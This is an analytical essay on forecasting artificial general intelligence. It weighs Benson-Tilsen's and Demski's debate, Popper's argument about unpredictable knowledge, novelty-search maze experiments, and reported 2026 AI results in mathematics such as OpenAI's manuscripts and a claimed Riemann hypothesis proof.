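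Language models arguably fall between these cases, since human writing contains some of what human minds have worked out. Demski identified the crux of the disagreement as whether the important parts of intelligence are adequately represented in the models and training data that developers will have soon. Benson-Tilsen doubts that they are. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the failed attempts and small judgements that led to them, most of which they could not write down if they tried. Demski thinks models can learn this kind of judgement by practising on problems with checkable answers. He expects that a model that keeps improving at proving theorems will eventually have to invent new abstractions while it reasons.

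### The missing update

When language models began to write fluently, most people concluded that the models were more intelligent than expected. Benson-Tilsen thinks they were right, but that they should also have concluded that fluent writing takes less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls this second conclusion the "missing update".

A small doubt about an assumption can greatly change an estimate. Suppose Anna gives a new machine a 5% chance of being generally intelligent, in which case it would certainly write well. She also assumes that no other kind of machine could. If the machine writes well and she keeps that assumption, she has to conclude that it is generally intelligent. But suppose she had allowed a 10% chance that the assumption was wrong, in which case a machine without general intelligence would have a 50% chance of writing well. Her estimate would then rise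 only to 51%, and her confidence that good writing does not require general intelligence would rise from 10% to 54%. If the machine then made mistakes that were four times as likely from a machine without general intelligence, she should lower the 51% to 21%.

The 2023 essay gives a reason to expect such mistakes. A person who can discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, almost certainly has a feel for the objects it describes. They can recognize the same structure elsewhere or predict what would change if an object had different properties. Developers train language models mainly on tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data, so a model can produce the right sentences without the understanding that a person who said them would have. In 2025, Demski found this pattern in a model that explained category theory without any errors he could detect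 but made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the ideas in an unfamiliar way.

Demski agrees with something like the missing update. In 2016 he privately gave deep learning a 50% chance of being the right approach to AGI, and he expected that a machine able to converse so well would also have more "actual understanding". But he draws a different lesson from his surprise, which is that AI advances incrementally and much of the progress comes from scaling up. He also considers a scenario in which no update is missing because the other abilities people expected to come with fluent conversation may still arrive, just as the first aeroplanes lacked most of the abilities of later ones.

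People can also overuse the missing update by concluding, whenever an AI system passes a test, that the test required less intelligence than they thought. Someone who always draws that conclusion cannot learn anything from the results. Anna's calculation avoids this problem because she assigned her probabilities before she saw the machine write.

### Predicting an idea and predicting its date

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt that anyone can survey the ideas still to come. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can scientifically predict how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history. In support of the second premise, he argued that no predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results, because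 to do so it would have to produce them already. He thought the same was true of a society of predictors.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, a person in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realizes that he has just invented it.

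The physicist David Deutsch builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he uses "prophecy" for claims about the future that depend on knowledge nobody has yet. In a 2012 essay in *Aeon*, he argued that AGI requires a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how minds create explanations. But he thought it plausible that just one idea was missing, because humans can create explanations and chimpanzees cannot, even though their genes differ very little. Someone can therefore consider the next idea unpredictable and still think it might come soon.

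The argument shows that a forecaster cannot write down the missing ideas in full, but it leaves open whether anyone can forecast when they will arrive. Chip engineers correctly predicted for decades that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, without knowing the designs that would make this possible. The Stone Age forecaster could also have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads without describing a wheel. Listing "continual learning" as a missing breakthrough is a prediction of this kind. It names a job that future ideas will do, so a forecaster can't tell from it whether the job will take one idea or ten.

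Benson-Tilsen himself gives probabilities, though he puts little trust in them. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45% chance in the 45 years or so after that, with a median around 2075. The midpoints of these ranges imply an annual chance of about 0.5% in the first period and 1.3% in the second. He expected the chance to rise because the field seemed to lack some necessary ideas, but he did not know how many, so the last could be only a couple of decades away. As with the power law for compute, a forecaster can assign probabilities without knowing of any upper bound. The probabilities are then spread over a long period, as Benson-Tilsen thinks they should be when so little is known.

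### A maze in which progress misleads

Even someone who knows the goal and can measure the distance to it may be measuring the wrong thing. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) by evolving small neural networks to steer simulated robots through two mazes. In one version, the robots that finished closest to the goal had the most offspring. Another version, called novelty search, ignored the goal and gave the most offspring to the robots whose finishing positions differed most from those of other robots, past and present. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times in each maze.

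In the easier maze, novelty search and selecting for closeness to the goal both always produced a robot that reached it, but selecting for closeness took about three times as many attempts. The harder maze had dead ends that came very near the goal. Novelty search succeeded there in 39 of 40 runs, choosing parents at random in 4, and selecting for closeness in 3. Robots on the right route had to move away from the goal first, so selecting for closeness eliminated them.

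If AI research resembles the harder maze, rising benchmark scores could lead developers into a dead end, and the remaining gap on a benchmark could not be used to estimate how much research remains. The experiment does not show which maze AI research resembles. It also does not show that AGI is far away, since novelty search usually reached the maze's goal without measuring the distance to it.

Novelty search also had the advantage of a bounded space, which researchers looking for ideas do not have. The robots could finish only at points on a flat, walled area, so a search that kept visiting new points would soon cover most of it. When Lehman and Stanley opened a gap in the outer wall, robots could be novel simply by wandering farther away, and both methods failed in nearly every run. Trying new things may therefore not be enough to search a space without a boundary.

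Benson-Tilsen argued that AI developers, unlike evolution, get most of their feedback from short tasks, which would be one reason to worry about dead ends. Benchmarks share this bias, since a good benchmark task is usually short, has a clear answer and resembles the other tasks in the set. Demski agreed that this bias should make AI systems unbalanced compared with evolved minds, but disagreed about whether the imbalance would stop them from speeding up AI research.

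### Finding ideas without knowing how many there are

Someone who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski compared it to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen can name a weakness of language models and Demski can suggest a fix, but after enough rounds Demski should expect weaknesses that nobody has named yet. To be confident that superintelligence is near, he would need an understanding of intelligence that covered all of them.

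Demski replied that this argument is much stronger for AI safety than for AI capabilities. People may not get another chance if a superintelligent system is unsafe in a way nobody anticipated, but developers can try a different training method if one fails. They can keep fixing problems until none are left, without knowing in advance how many there are.

This is a good answer to the claim that developers need a complete theory before they can succeed, but it doesn't give a date, because the time they need still depends on the number of moles. If each mole takes four months, five take less than two years and fifty take almost seventeen. Demski avoids this problem only if AI systems become good enough at the game to take over before people finish it. He considers this possible even if the systems still have basic limitations.

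Benson-Tilsen's prior has a similar gap. AGI may need several ideas that silicon does not contain by default, but people are trying to build it, as Demski said of bridges. In his closing remarks, Benson-Tilsen answered that knowing people are trying is not enough to predict success within a few years. He would first want to see a proof of concept for the core elements, and he does not think language models provide one.

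Demski also doubts that AGI requires completely new ideas. He describes a "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. Adding what can be inferred from examples gives a larger "inductive closure". As evidence that models can infer new knowledge, he cites work by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model only on the inputs and outputs of a function and found that it could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because he thinks the model only attached a name to something it could already represent. He argues that a child forms the concept of a chair largely independently and learns the word afterwards.

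If existing ideas are enough for AGI, the space has a boundary, but it could still be very large. With 10,000 published ideas about AI, there are about 50 million ways to combine two and 167 billion ways to combine three. Researchers would need good judgement or cheap experiments to find the useful combinations. If AGI needs an idea that is not among the 10,000 and does not follow from them, no combination will work.

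The dispute over creativity is harder to settle because the word has no fixed meaning. By a literal standard, a calculator is creative when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Demski worries about the opposite mistake of continually redefining creativity as whatever AI systems cannot do yet. One way to prevent this is to name a test in advance. A commenter on the exchange considered poor planning and decision-making a stronger objection than a lack of creativity, and said that time horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. About eight months later, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR's tasks are tidier than most real software work.

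The exchange changed Demski's forecast more than Benson-Tilsen's. Benson-Tilsen was arguing against a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030. Demski ended at about 30%, which he described as down from 50%, and later listed 60%, 50% and 30% as estimates he had given during the debate. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at less than 4%, but clearly above 0.1%. He said he would also disagree with an estimate of 15%, but would not find it so strange.

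### Three predictions

Benson-Tilsen dislikes being asked for concrete predictions, because people make many sound judgements that they could not turn into a bet. He still named three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those people come up with;
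- do insightful science on their own;
- perform as well as the leading models of the time with 300 times less training data.

The third prediction appears to have held so far. He later said he meant a model trained on about ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by the age of 40. Someone who read a 100,000-word book every week from the age of 10 would have read about 1,560 books by then. Ten times that many books is around 2 billion tokens, and Meta used more than 7,000 times as many tokens to train Llama 3. He would not count a small model that learned from the internal activity of a larger one, since the larger model would already have used the data.

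Mathematics has provided the most evidence about the other two, though an early claim was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list did not know about. The solutions were not new discoveries, but finding them was useful and resembles the search through existing research that Demski has in mind.

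The results of 2026 are much more impressive. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, organized into 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results came from a fixed procedure that used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The model's actual success rate may differ, because OpenAI chose what to publish and one group can cover several problems.

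OpenAI's published proofs are probably mostly right, but nobody has checked them all. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals, which came within 24 hours of the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error in one paper affected two others, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts.

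### Solving problems and forming concepts

Even if every proof is correct, the manuscripts do not necessarily refute the first prediction, which is about concepts. In the comments on his 2023 essay, Benson-Tilsen wrote that AI systems would do very impressive things on "highly algebraic" problems, where the necessary concepts already exist and only need to be manipulated. He expected them to have more trouble inventing concepts to understand some material, then inventing further concepts to understand those, and so on. He assumed that human mathematics mixes both kinds of work, and said he could be wrong about how much of each a given problem requires.

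There is some evidence that OpenAI's model posed some questions itself, in addition to solving problems that people gave it. Several mathematicians suspected this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. It would help to know whether the model chose the questions, because choosing a good question is closer to forming a concept than answering one is.

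Many people can't follow the manuscripts, so it is hard to judge whether they contain interesting new concepts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. So a result can be useful before anyone has learned a concept from it. If the proofs contain good concepts, mathematicians may take years to find them.

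The clearest account of who contributed what comes from a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found the proof with Claude. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relied on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he replaced this technique with successive transformations and that Claude calculated how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that it far outpaced him near the end. He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

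By this account, a person supplied at least one of the main new ideas and Claude did much of the hardest work. The number theorist Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures people built. Her comments and Kim's come from 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times*.

The proof looks likely to be valid. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland ran the Lean code on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but people still have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code adds no hidden assumptions. 72news.ru says that researchers had verified the proof by late November. Alpöge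 has not published a version that people can read, and the machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

The other prominent claims are weaker evidence of independent insight. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had also been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, and OpenAI denied it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper, though Hansen thought the code contained a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist and a harsh critic of OpenAI's announcement,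 looked through the 1,147-page manuscript and wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw few of the new ideas the subject needs.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude did not make the discovery on its own.

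A commenter on the 2023 essay suggested a test that would separate the two kinds of work more cleanly. A system would learn mathematics from only the basic axioms of set theory, without seeing any human proofs, problems or definitions, and would then have to solve more than 95% of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benson-Tilsen said this would be really crazy to see and would probably mean the system had come up with interesting concepts. He was much less sure about a system that solved only a quarter of the problems. The 2026 results don't come from this kind of test, since they build on human mathematics.

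Benson-Tilsen can therefore still hold his first two predictions, and the few years he allowed are not over. But doing so now requires a large missing update of its own. If a model can settle hundreds of open research problems without forming new concepts, then research mathematics needs fewer new concepts than most people thought, and AI research might too. This would favour Demski, who gave people a 30% chance of building superintelligence within a few years of having AI systems that could correctly but uncreatively search and combine existing ideas. In 2025 he imagined such systems arriving by mid-2027, with AI-assisted programming and mathematics both mostly working.

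Benson-Tilsen's best reply is probably that mathematics offers better feedback than AI research does. A computer can check a proof in Lean step by step, so mathematics is unusually well suited to systems that learn from clear and quick feedback. AI researchers can run experiments and see whether a score improves, but they have no comparable way to check whether a design is a step toward general intelligence or a dead end close to the goal.
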